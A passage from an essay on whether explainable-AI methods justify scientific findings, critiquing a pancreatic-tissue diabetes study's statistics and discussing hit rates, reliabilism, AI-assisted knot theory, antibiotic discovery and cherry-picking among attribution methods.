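Klein and colleagues used the attention scores to find the important patches, and attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to find the important pixels within them. Since the resulting maps don't show why a region matters, the researchers then searched the high-scoring patches for recurring structures and chose islets, fat cells and connective tissue. They marked examples by hand on 44 of the 600 single-stain slides, then trained another network to outline these structures on all the slides.

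This allowed them to measure the size and number of islets and fat cell clusters, the amount of connective tissue, and the average distance from an islet to the nearest fat cell. They call these measurements biomarkers. They then used a regression to see which biomarkers were associated with diabetes, controlling for age, sex, body mass index, tumours and chronic pancreatitis, and allowing for differences between hospitals and between stains.

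The study has all four elements of Oh's cycle. The trained networks provide the model behaviour, and the maps are the explanations. The researchers used domain knowledge to choose the stains, recognise structures in the patches and interpret the results. Oh counts the regression as the empirical validation. However, Klein and colleagues don't describe using its results to retrain the networks or improve the maps, so they seem to have gone through the cycle only once.

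The researchers themselves added the measurement of distance between islets and fat cells, which Oh emphasises most. The network could detect an islet and a fat cell in the same patch, but it could not measure the distance between an islet in one patch and a fat cell in another, because the sum z does not record where on the slide each patch was.

They had a good reason to, because they wanted to know whether fat cells release substances that harm nearby islets. They cite a 2019 article for this idea, written by Felicia Gerst, one of the study's joint first authors, and others. Oh writes that the hypothesis "emerged directly from XAI-guided analysis" (XAI means explainable AI), but it seems to be older than the network.

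The maps also did little to test the idea. Attention to fat cells was higher in donors without diabetes on single-stain slides that marked fat, but higher in donors with diabetes on fluorescent slides. Klein and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of image directly, and they take the second result to suggest that fat cells may have a critical role. But if either result can be read as a sign that fat cells matter, neither is strong evidence that they do. The article also doesn't describe a test like DeGrave and colleagues' letter swap on X-rays, such as painting out the fat cells to see whether the prediction changes.

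The connective tissue finding is better evidence that the method is useful. None of the six stains was meant to mark connective tissue, but it was still visible on the single-stain slides, and attention to it was higher in donors with diabetes. Earlier studies had already reported scarring in diabetes, so this was not new. It does suggest that researchers can use the maps to find a real feature they had not set out to mark, which is a small part of the track record that Oh's argument depends on.

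### Six slides from each person

The regression gives each biomarker a coefficient b. The odds of diabetes change by a factor of e^b when the biomarker rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the regression stays the same. For the distance to fat cells, b is −0.633 and e^b is 0.53, so a donor whose islets are one standard deviation further from fat has about half the odds of diabetes.

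The p-values are harder to interpret because the regression treats the 600 slides as independent observations, although they come from only 100 donors. The usual remedy is to include a random effect for each donor, which accounts for the similarity between slides from the same donor. Klein and colleagues explain that they couldn't do this. All six slides from a donor have the same diabetes status, so a separate baseline for each donor would have fitted the data perfectly and left no variation for the biomarkers to explain.

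That is a good reason not to use this particular remedy, but it doesn't turn 100 people into 600. Six measurements of one donor can reduce measurement error, but they say nothing about anyone else. As a rough correction, one can multiply each standard error by

√(1 + 5ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between measurements of the same biomarker on different slides from the same donor. If the slides have nothing in common, ρ is 0 and no correction is necessary. If they are all alike, ρ is 1 and the standard errors are too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The last column of the table shows what would happen in that case.

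| Biomarker | Coefficient | Change in odds | Reported p | p if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from islets to fat cells | −0.633 | × 0.53 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| Amount of connective tissue | 0.524 | × 1.69 | below 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Area of fat clusters | 0.266 | × 1.30 | 0.035 | 0.39 |
| Number of fat clusters | −0.401 | × 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.30 |
| Size of islets | −0.237 | × 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

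The right p-values probably lie between the last two columns. At the usual 0.05 level, the area of fat clusters stops being significant once ρ passes about 0.03, the distance to fat cells once it passes about 0.17, and connective tissue once it passes about 0.73. The slides are neighbouring slices of the same tissue, each only 2 to 4 micrometres thick, so they are probably quite similar, although the software found islets less reliably with some stains than with others.

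The distance may need the full correction. Klein and colleagues measured it only on the insulin-stained slides when they compared the two groups, and it is unclear whether they measured it on the other slides for the regression. If they didn't, each donor has just one distance, which they counted six times in the regression.

That group comparison used one distance per donor, so it doesn't have this problem, and it found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in donors with diabetes. But it didn't control for other variables. People with diabetes were also heavier on average, and heavier people tended to have larger clusters of fat in the pancreas. The difference in distance between the two groups is therefore fairly secure, but it is uncertain how much of it has to do with diabetes.

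A second analysis used the fluorescent slides, with one set of measurements per donor instead of six. Age, body mass index and chronic pancreatitis were significantly associated with diabetes status, but no tissue biomarker was. Klein and colleagues say that having fewer measurements made this analysis less sensitive. They also couldn't measure connective tissue on these slides, so the result doesn't refute the first analysis. But much of the first analysis's greater sensitivity may have come from counting each donor six times.

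### Choosing and testing on the same donors

The researchers also used the same people to choose the biomarkers and to test them. Suppose the 35 donors with diabetes happened to have more connective tissue than the others, although people with diabetes in general do not. A network trained on these donors could learn to use the difference, the maps would highlight it, and the regression would find it too. The regression would add little evidence that the difference holds for people with diabetes in general, because the same chance difference would have produced both results.

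The size of this problem depends on how many features the researchers could have chosen. If someone tests 20 features that have nothing to do with diabetes, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Klein and colleagues settled on only a few biomarkers, and earlier research supported most of them, so their risk was much lower. They also describe their method of finding biomarkers as largely unbiased because the network started without prior knowledge of the disease, but such a network can learn quirks of the sample as easily as signs of disease.

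They could have chosen the biomarkers using the 75 training donors and tested them on the other 25. But with perhaps nine cases of diabetes among the 25, that test would have missed most real effects, so a convincing one needs new donors.

### The evidence about β-cells

Oh puts the most emphasis on another result, reporting that markers of α-cells, δ-cells and nerves predicted diabetes better than markers of β-cells. Oh says this challenges the view that the disease centres on β-cells.

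The best model used α-cells, δ-cells and nerves, but it could not have used an insulin stain because its slides had none. The study compared two sets of three stains, and the set with insulin also had stains for vessels and fat instead of nerves. Klein and colleagues think the set without insulin probably did better partly because two of its stains mark only islets, which gave the network more robust information about them.

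The single-stain slides allow a more direct comparison. The stains for β-cells, α-cells and δ-cells all gave AUROCs of around 0.84. Only the nerve stain did noticeably better, at 0.895.

Even the nerve result is ambiguous, because the stain marks tubulin beta 3, a protein also present at much lower levels in islet cells, including β-cells. Klein and colleagues say that the first set of stains may therefore have included indirect information about β-cells, and that it remains unclear whether the changes they saw were in nerve fibres, islet cells or both. Oh doesn't mention this, although it was already in Klein and colleagues' October 2024 preprint.

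The difference in accuracy between the two sets was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test compared 15 training runs on the same 25 donors. It shows that the first set would probably give higher accuracy again if someone retrained the networks and tested them on these donors, but not whether it would do so with other donors.

Even if it did, and the nerve stain marked only nerves, β-cells might still be the main cause of the disease. A β-cell can stop working properly without looking very different under a microscope, while a consequence of the disease elsewhere in the tissue may be easy to see. In their introduction, Klein and colleagues call β-cell failure the key feature of type 2 diabetes, and they present the result as a reason to study the structure of all the islet cells more closely.

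### What the researchers claim and what Oh claims

Klein and colleagues mostly describe their results as refining existing hypotheses and providing a foundation for research into possible targets for diagnosis and treatment. Their wording became more careful between the preprint, where the associations "argue for" an effect of substances from fat cells on the islets, and the final article, where they "support the hypothesis" that such substances could harm the islets. In the German Center for Diabetes Research (DZD) press release *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Detects Type 2 Diabetes in Pancreatic Tissue*, Robert Wagner, who initiated the project, says that nearby fat cells "could influence" the islets and calls the findings starting points for further research.

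The final article is less cautious elsewhere, proposing that fat cells and nerves play a central role in islet failure. DZD's *Artificial Intelligence Decodes Tissue Characteristics of Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) goes further and credits the models with identifying which structures play a central role in the disease.

Oh calls the findings "genuine contributions to understanding T2D pathogenesis" (how type 2 diabetes develops) and says statistical analysis validated them. But the regression on diabetes status tests only whether the biomarkers are associated with the disease. Islets could be closer to fat because fat damages them, because diabetes causes fat to build up, or because something else causes both. The regression could give the same coefficient in all three cases.

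Another regression comes closer to testing the mechanism. Klein and colleagues estimated insulin secretion from fasting blood samples, which they had for 91 of the donors. If nearby fat cells impair the islets, donors whose fat cells are closer to their islets should release less insulin. The coefficient was in the expected direction but small (0.053) and not significant (p = 0.184), even though they again counted each donor six times.

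The other results for fat are hard to reconcile. Donors with more clusters of fat cells released less insulin. Klein and colleagues suggest this is because more clusters mean that fat has spread further into the tissue and closer to the islets. But donors with more clusters were also less likely to have diabetes, while those with larger clusters were more likely to have diabetes but released *more* insulin. This may be because each coefficient is estimated with the other biomarkers held fixed, and because the body can compensate for early diabetes by releasing more insulin. Still, these results don't clearly favour the hypothesis that fat harms the islets.

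The area of fat clusters was also larger in donors who had had diabetes longer. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that fat contributes to the progression of the disease, but one would also expect it if the disease caused fat to accumulate.

### The corroboration so far and what is missing

Some corroboration comes from outside the networks and their explanations. Klein and colleagues cite a six-year study in Japan in which fat in the pancreas predicted later diabetes in lean people, which is useful evidence because the fat came first. They also cite a 2025 study that found more fat cells in the pancreas of people with diabetes, along with β-cells that had become less specialised. *Data-driven abdominal phenotypes of type 2 diabetes*, which analyses CT scans, also cites earlier work linking the disease to more fat in the pancreas.

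All this makes it more plausible that pancreatic fat matters. But evidence about the total amount of fat doesn't show whether the fat's distance from the islets matters, or whether fat cells act on islets through the substances they release.

The easiest missing check is to repeat the regression with one row per donor. Anyone can do this, because the team has published its code and, as TU Dresden (2026) notes, the full dataset. A replication would take longer, because researchers would need to fix the biomarkers and the analysis in advance and then measure tissue from new donors, preferably at other hospitals. No such replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. To settle the question about nerves, researchers could add a stain that marks nerve fibres but not islet cells.

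None of these checks would show that fat cells harm islets. To test that, researchers could randomly divide healthy human islets into two groups and grow one in fluid from a culture of pancreatic fat cells and the other in fluid from a culture of different cells. They would then add glucose and measure how much insulin each group released. Finding no difference would count against the hypothesis, at least for substances that survive in the fluid. If the islets exposed to the fat cells' fluid released less insulin, researchers could block the substances in it one at a time to find the one responsible.

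That would show that fat cells can harm islets in a dish. To find out whether they do so in a living pancreas, researchers could reduce the fat around the islets in diabetic animals, without changing the animals' overall weight, and see whether insulin secretion recovers.

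## What the explanation adds when an experiment does the confirming

Oh holds that explanations help to justify what scientists conclude. The simplest objection is that if an independent test confirms a hypothesis, the test justifies it, and the explanation e was only a source of ideas. For example, if someone grew human islets in fluid from pancreatic fat cells and the islets released less insulin, biologists would have good evidence that fat cells can harm islets. That evidence would be just as strong without the network and its heat maps.

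The objection is sound when the test is nearly conclusive. Most tests aren't, and then it matters how often ideas from that source turn out to be true.

### Discovery and justification

Since Hans Reichenbach's work in the 1930s, philosophers have distinguished the "context of discovery", in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, from the "context of justification", in which they give reasons to believe it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses this distinction to explain why scientists are much more optimistic about neural networks than philosophers are. Opacity is a problem when researchers treat a model's output as a finding, as they do with a predicted protein structure, because they can't examine the reasoning behind it. If they use the output only to decide what to investigate, and justify the result in some other way, opacity isn't a problem.

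One of Duede's examples is an earthquake study by Phoebe DeVries and colleagues. The best theory of where aftershocks occur had an AUROC of 0.583, not much better than the 0.5 of guessing. DeVries's group trained a network that scored 0.85, so the locations were evidently more predictable than the theory implied. The group then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede says that a theory revised to include them has to be justified in the usual ways, by fitting the rest of physics and predicting aftershocks better than the old theory.

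Duede presents this as a discovery made without interpreting the network. That seems true only in the narrow sense that nobody inspected the weights or computed attributions. An account of which physical quantities h's predictions follow is still an explanation of what h does. Without it, the geophysicists would have known that a better theory was possible but not what it should include. The case shows that scientists can do without knowing how h works inside, but it doesn't show that they can do without any e.

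Gambhir and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view, since they require a genuine discovery to be both interpretable and explainable. This requirement rules out the aftershock study if it applies to h, but Duede can accept it if it applies to what scientists end up believing, since the revised theory consists of quantities every geophysicist understands.

Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give explanations a larger role in discovery. They list four things that exploration can achieve: a starting point for research, a demonstration that something can be done, a possible explanation of a phenomenon, and a judgement about whether a model suits its target. They argue that e contributes to these in ways that h alone does not. Cognitive scientists, for example, might train a network on a task that brains also perform, use an explanation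 method to work out what procedure it learned, and then test whether brains use the same one.

Zednik and Boelsen's other main example, which they admit is hypothetical, uses counterfactual explanations of a model that predicts diabetes. Many overweight people never develop the disease. Suppose the method shows that the model's predicted risk falls most when a patient both loses weight and stops having sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. Scientists might then investigate whether excess weight leads to diabetes mainly in people who also have sleep apnea. Zednik and Boelsen call such causal inferences insecure because the model may be wrong, and losing weight could lower its prediction without lowering the patient's actual risk.

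Duede could agree up to this point. But the published version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also claims that explanations make research more efficient than machine learning alone would. If that means more true hypotheses for the same number of tests, discovery and justification are hard to separate, because a source whose suggestions are often true gives people some reason to believe its next one.

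### What a hit rate is worth

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 1% of the hypotheses a field could test are true. The test has 80% power, which means that a true hypothesis passes 80% of the time, and a false one passes 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and 80 of those pass. Of the 9,900 false ones, 495 pass. The probability that a hypothesis is true, given that it passed, is

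80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

Now suppose researchers test only the candidates that an explanation method suggests, and 25% of these are true. Out of 400 candidates, 100 are true, and 80 of those pass. Of the 300 false ones, 15 pass. The probability becomes

80 / (80 + 15) ≈ 84%

The test and its result are the same in both cases, but one hypothesis is probably false and the other is probably true. The formula for odds makes the two contributions easier to compare:

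odds after the test = odds before the test × (power / false-positive rate)

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.8/0.05 = 16. A hypothesis from the explanation method starts with odds of 1:3 instead of 1:99, which is 33 times higher. In this example, e contributes more evidence than the experiment does. It also reduces the average number of tests researchers run for each true hypothesis that passes from 125 to 5.

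With a much stricter test, where the hypothesis came from hardly matters. If only one false hypothesis in 10,000 passed, the two probabilities would be 98.8% and 99.96%. So the objection is nearly right about very strong tests, but it is wrong about a single experiment with the usual 5% threshold.

The benefit depends on three conditions. One is that e's suggestions are better than what researchers would have tested anyway. If a quarter of the researchers' own ideas are true, a method with the same hit rate adds nothing.

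Researchers also have to know the hit rate. They can estimate it without knowing which hypotheses are true, because if q is the hit rate,

share of candidates that pass = 0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.75q

If 95 of 400 candidates pass, the share is 23.75%, so q is 25%. But the calculation works only if someone has counted all 400, including the 305 that failed.

Finally, the test needs fresh data, which the pancreas study lacked. If a quirk in the sample suggested a false hypothesis, the same sample will tend to confirm it, so false candidates might pass 60% of the time instead of 5%. A candidate that passed would then be true with probability

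0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6) ≈ 31%

which is barely more than the 25% it started with.

None of this requires e to be faithful to h. A method that misdescribed h but was right about f a quarter of the time would be just as good a source of hypotheses, and so would a chemist whose guesses were right as often.

### Trusting a process without explaining it

The idea that a good record can justify a belief, even if no one can explain the record, is close to Durán's computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. "True" here means roughly "adequate for the purpose at hand". Oh describes the view as frequentist, or based on how often outputs have been right. But in the 2025 account, Durán prefers to define reliability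 by how often the algorithm *would* be right over an appropriate range of cases, so a short lucky streak isn't enough to make an algorithm reliable.

Since nobody can observe that directly, Durán proposes three groups of indicators:

- *Technical performance*: accuracy, low error rates, good handling of data, validation against independent measurements, and a history of success with the same techniques.
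- *Computer-based scientific practice*: whether the people who built the algorithm had the right expertise and built accepted theories, concepts and causal structures into it.
- *Social construction of reliability*: whether the algorithm and its outputs stand up to debate, further experiments and attempts at replication by the wider scientific community.

Durán argues that good technical performance is not enough to justify believing a model's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and it scored an AUROC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. But Wu and Zhang did not use what criminologists know, and whether someone is a criminal depends partly on laws and social conditions that cannot be seen in a face. Durán concludes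 that they had no justification for believing the network's verdicts.

Durán prefers the example of a system, built by the company BenevolentAI, that suggested treating COVID-19 with baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The builders had included knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other doctors objected that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The team largely accepted this limit, and further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion.

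An explanation method with a hit rate of 25% is not reliable by Durán's definition, since most of its suggestions are false. Anyone who believed them without testing them would be unjustified. But Durán's standard can also apply to the whole procedure of testing e's suggestions on fresh data. In the example above, that procedure is right 84% of the time, while the same test on unselected hypotheses is right 14% of the time. The explanation is therefore part of what makes the procedure reliable. This seems to be the best argument for Oh's claim that the justification belongs to the whole cycle, and it means that e contributes more than a mere source of ideas would.

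It also partly answers a doubt that Duede raises in a footnote. Duede says nobody has yet established reasons to trust a network's outputs that depend neither on its internal logic nor merely on its past accuracy. Durán's second and third groups are attempts to supply such reasons.

However, no list of indicators would show whether a method's hit rate is 25% or 2%, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them and what to do when they conflict. Durán also warns that an algorithm may be reliable in only some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Likewise, a hit rate measured on protein models may not hold for tissue slides. Knowing why a method works would help researchers judge where else it will work, so explaining the process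 has some value even for a reliabilist.

### When the test is a proof

Mathematics shows most clearly what an explanation does when something else confirms the result. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) studied knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that don't change when the loop bends. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra, while others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. The team suspected that the two kinds were related but didn't know how.

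They calculated the invariants of about 2.7 million knots and trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric quantities. It was right for 78% of the knots held back for testing, against 25% for chance. To find out what it relied on, they calculated for each input xᵢ

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's loss, a measure of its error. A large rᵢ means that small changes to the input make a large difference to the error. Three inputs stood out. They were a length λ and the two parts of a complex number μ, which together describe the shape of a tube-like region around the knot. A second network that received only these three did as well as the first, which was a good check on the attribution.

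The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the "natural slope":

slope = Re(λ/μ)

where Re means the real part. A straight line based on the slope alone predicted the signature as accurately as the original network had. The slope is roughly twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of −18.6, and its signature is −8.

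The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature (σ) is never large compared with the knot's volume:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. The team found counterexamples after building about 36,000 knots of a special kind from braids.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, prove a result that shows what goes wrong. Take three strands of a suitable knot that run in the same direction, and give them n full twists. For large n, the slope changes by about −9n and twice the signature by about −8n, so the gap grows by about 1 with every twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants can save the conjecture. The theorem they eventually proved is

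|2σ − slope| < c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c. The injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops. Heavy twisting creates such loops, which makes the right-hand side large enough.

The false conjecture shows that agreement with many examples can be a weak test. It matched the data on more than a million knots, but most of these were ordinary knots like the ones that had suggested it. It failed when mathematicians looked for knots that might break it.

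The attribution's contribution is harder to judge. Duede says it added "nothing of epistemic relevance", because the team could have tried different combinations of inputs until they found the best one. This would have been feasible, since 12 inputs give only 220 sets of three. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, doubts that the team needed a neural network. Only three inputs mattered, the relationship was simple and there were millions of examples, so conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Both are probably right about what was possible, but most instruments only save work that people could in principle do another way.

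Their criticism applies less well to the team's other result, which concerns the mathematics of symmetry. A conjecture open for 40 years says that certain polynomials depend only on certain graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The graphs have up to 362,880 points, too many to study by eye. The team trained a neural network to predict the polynomials, then used an attribution method to find which parts of each graph it relied on. Lines of one type, called extremal reflections, appeared in those parts unusually often. The network's input did not include the types of the lines, and the mathematicians had not expected this type to matter.

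Thinking about it led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved that every graph has at least one such split that gives the right polynomial. They conjectured that every such split does, and checked this on about three million graphs. If true, it would settle the original conjecture for these symmetries. Davis accepts that other statistical methods would not have done as well here, and that the mathematicians learned something new from the attribution.

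In both cases a proof fully justifies the theorem, so the explanation method's hit rate does not affect the reasons for believing it. The attribution may still have contributed to understanding. The proof about knots constructs a surface that has the knot as its edge and follows the natural slope as closely as possible. An older theorem gives the signature in terms of any such surface, so a reader can see why the geometry limits the signature. The natural slope, which the attribution helped people find, is central to seeing this.

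Not every proof is so helpful. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof was found with the AI system Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That makes the result certain, but nobody could understand why it is true by reading 17 million lines.

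### Credit for the model and credit for the explanation

In the laboratory, it is easy to give the explanation e credit that belongs to the model h. Felix Wong and James Collins describe their group's search for new antibiotics in Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023). The group tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which killed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used the networks to make predictions for 12,076,365 other compounds. They kept the 3,646 that the networks predicted to be effective and safe and that were also chemically new and suitable as medicines.

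Up to this point, the group had predictions but no explanations. It then searched 380 of the remaining compounds for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that accounts for most of its predicted activity. The method repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and runs the network on what is left. If a small fragment still gets a high score, it is the rationale.

Two compounds with the same rationale worked against drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory, and one reduced such infections in two kinds of test on mice. Further experiments showed that the compounds disrupt a difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. The networks could not have revealed this, because they had no information about how any drug works.

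Besides the list of predicted compounds to test, the rationale provided the hypothesis that other molecules with the same fragment would work too. Chemists can test this hypothesis about the whole class by making new members of it.

Wong and Collins also say that their laboratory tests of these compounds showed a substantial increase in "true discovery rates". The case is unusual in including a claim about a hit rate, but the briefing gives no figures. Lynn Silver, a consultant, says in the briefing that the work may well improve the odds compared with random screening. That comparison measures the combined effect of the network and the rationales. Measuring what the rationales add would require comparing high-scoring compounds that have a rationale with equally high-scoring compounds that don't. If both groups were active equally often, the rationales would have added nothing to the hit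 rate, although they might still have helped chemists see what the active compounds had in common.

### Ideas that people did not have before

Other researchers have searched a network for concepts that no expert had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human player by training only against itself. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and showed them to four of the world's top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions.

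The AlphaZero study with four grandmasters tests whether people can learn what the network has learned, which the other cases leave out. A grandmaster who finds better moves after studying a concept has some understanding *with* the model, even without being able to say how AlphaZero works. But with only four players, it is hard to separate the effect of learning a concept from the effect of practice. A good control group would be grandmasters who spent the same time on equally difficult positions chosen without the concepts.

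Chess is also an unusually easy case, because the rules are fully known and AlphaZero plays better than any human. If its evaluation of a position differs from a grandmaster's, AlphaZero's is probably right. Biologists have no such reason to defer to a network when its prediction about a protein conflicts with their own view.

Biologists have mostly started with concepts they already know. Posner and colleagues describe features in protein models such as ESM-2 that match binding sites. These features came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the activity inside the first as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

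The confirmation here comes from existing biological knowledge, which the autoencoder did not receive, so it corroborates the features that match. It is weaker evidence about the features that don't match, which are where any discoveries would be. Suppose an autoencoder finds 10,000 features, and biologists already know of 100 kinds of site. If 80 of those kinds each match one feature, the method has found 80% of the known kinds. The share of its features that correspond to something real could still be anywhere from 0.8% (80 in 10,000) to nearly 100%.

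To find out, biologists could choose some of the unmatched features at random, write down what each one implies about proteins, and test it in the laboratory. Choosing the most interesting-looking features would make a discovery more likely but the estimate of the hit rate less accurate. The result might not carry over to other models, since similar methods applied to models of single cells found associations rather than causes.

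### The failures that nobody counts

Researchers can't work out a hit rate from successes alone, however many they have. Suppose they have published ten papers, each reporting a hypothesis that came from an explanation and passed a test. With the power and false-positive rate used earlier, getting ten passes would take about 42 tests if the hit rate were 25%, and about 174 if it were 1%. The papers would look the same in both cases, though eight or nine of the ten hypotheses would probably be true in the first case and only one or two in the second.

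Researchers have little reason to write about the other tests. The knot paper is better than most, because it reports the false conjecture along with the theorem. But Davis still wants to know how many experiments the team ran with different forms of the graphs, and how many succeeded. Without those numbers, it isn't clear how much useful guidance the network gave. Davis also points out that the results became famous because AI was involved, so everyone on the team, including the mathematicians, had an interest in emphasising AI's role.

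Simulations can provide a first estimate with little effort. In the gene experiment by Chen and colleagues, 40 of 1,000 genes affected the simulated drug response, so a gene chosen at random had a 4% chance of being one of them. Researchers could compare that 4% with the share of such genes among the top 40 in an attribution ranking. The result would hold only for data that behave like the simulation.

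A trial would give better evidence. Before testing anything, researchers would list every hypothesis that the explanation e suggests. Specialists who have not seen e would write a second list, and a third would be based only on the predictions of the model h. Colleagues who don't know which list each hypothesis came from would then test them all on new data and publish every result. If the hypotheses from e passed more often than those on either of the other lists, that would be evidence that e adds something to both expert judgement and the model's predictions.

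Such a trial would have to account for the specialist's judgment, because an explanation is rarely a hypothesis by itself. Somebody has to look at a heat map or a ranking, decide which parts are worth pursuing, and turn them into a claim about f. A high hit rate might therefore be due to the specialist's choices rather than the explanation. To separate the two, the researchers could give some specialists a real explanation and others one computed from a network with random weights, without telling them which they had.

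## Whether domain knowledge corrects explanations or bends them

In Oh's cycle, specialists use their knowledge of the subject both to choose an explanation method and to interpret the result. Oh expects this knowledge to correct mistakes. But it could also introduce them, if specialists keep the explanations that fit their beliefs and find reasons to discard the rest.

### What only a specialist can tell

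*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as a feature that predicts the outcome but has no meaningful connection to the process that produces the outcome. One example is a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. If the tag appears only on the X-rays of younger children, a network can estimate age from the tag as easily as from the bones. Nothing in the network distinguishes the medically meaningful signal from the one produced by record-keeping. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding which signals are spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

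Some scientists and journalists have hoped that machine learning could draw conclusions from data without any such expertise. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) calls this hope the "theory-free ideal", where theory includes any prior knowledge or conception of the subject. Andrews argues that the ideal is confused because machine learning is a kind of induction (generalising from observed cases to new ones), which always needs assumptions that go beyond the observations.

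Suppose, for example, that wheat fields have either high or low rainfall and either high or low nitrogen, which makes four kinds of field. Researchers know whether the yield is good or poor in three of them. Both answers for the fourth are consistent with the data, so if every pattern of yields is equally likely, any method of guessing will be right half the time. To do better, researchers have to assume something, for instance that rain and nitrogen act separately. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Andrews cites, generalize this by proving that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible patterns.

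Andrews supports the argument with two cases. One is the protein model AlphaFold 2, whose builders used biological knowledge throughout. They knew, for example, that if two distant parts of a protein tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds. The builders gave the network this evolutionary information and penalised it during training for shapes that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds.

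The other case is a popular method for mapping cells. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, then use software to compress the measurements into a two-dimensional picture, in which they look for groups of similar cells. Supporters present the method as free of human bias. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew, the picture showed groupings that didn't exist, and nobody could have recovered the original shape from it. The method contained assumptions that its users hadn't examined.

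Two cases chosen to make a point can't show that more theory generally leads to better science. But the general argument is sound, so critics can't object to post-hoc explanations merely because people bring theory to them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about research on the internals of networks, where researchers' theories affect everything from how they state the problem to what they take a feature to mean.

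But even if some theory is unavoidable, some uses of it can do harm. Termine and colleagues complain that calling everything theory-laden blurs the difference between building a model and using one. Andrews also accepts that research must not beg the question, which is the danger here. AlphaFold's builders could put in as much theory as they liked because they then compared its predictions with structures that other scientists had measured, and a mistaken theory would have led to wrong shapes. Explanations seldom face such a test because, as Oh points out, researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare them with, and a mistaken theory can go unnoticed if the only test is a specialist's approval.

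### How agreement can come cheap

Suppose a wheat model has ten input features, and an agronomist expects nitrogen to matter most to the crop. Several attribution methods are available, and they disagree. Each method has a 60% chance of ranking nitrogen first if the agronomist is right, and a 10% chance if the agronomist is wrong. For simplicity, assume their errors are independent.

An honest agronomist who hopes to find that nitrogen matters most might try one explanation method, see rainfall ranked first, decide that the method handles correlated features badly, and try another. The agronomist might continue until a method ranks nitrogen first, then report that result in the paper.

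| What the agronomist does | Chance of reporting "nitrogen first" if it is true | Chance if it is false | Effect on the odds that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one method, chosen in advance | 60% | 10% | × 6 |
| Tries up to 5 methods until one agrees | 99% | 41% | × 2.4 |
| Tries up to 20 methods or settings until one agrees | nearly 100% | 88% | × 1.1 |

Someone who started out 50% confident should become 86% confident in the first case, 71% in the second and only 53% in the third. In all three cases, the published sentence would be that an established method ranked nitrogen first.

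Reporting all the results removes this problem. If three of five methods rank nitrogen first, the odds rise by a factor of about 43. If only one does, they fall by a factor of about 4. So an agronomist who tried all five and reported only the one that agreed would be presenting evidence against the hypothesis as evidence for it. In practice, agreement among several methods would raise the odds less, because the methods all describe the same h and can share its mistakes. The agronomist could also try several models and report only the one that agreed, since equally accurate models can rely on different features.

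The agronomist's doubts about the first method may have been reasonable. Someone who was 95% sure about nitrogen should still be about 89% sure after one method gives a conflicting result, and may well be right that the method is at fault. The mistake is to reject methods because their results conflict with the belief, and then count the remaining method's result as independent support for it.

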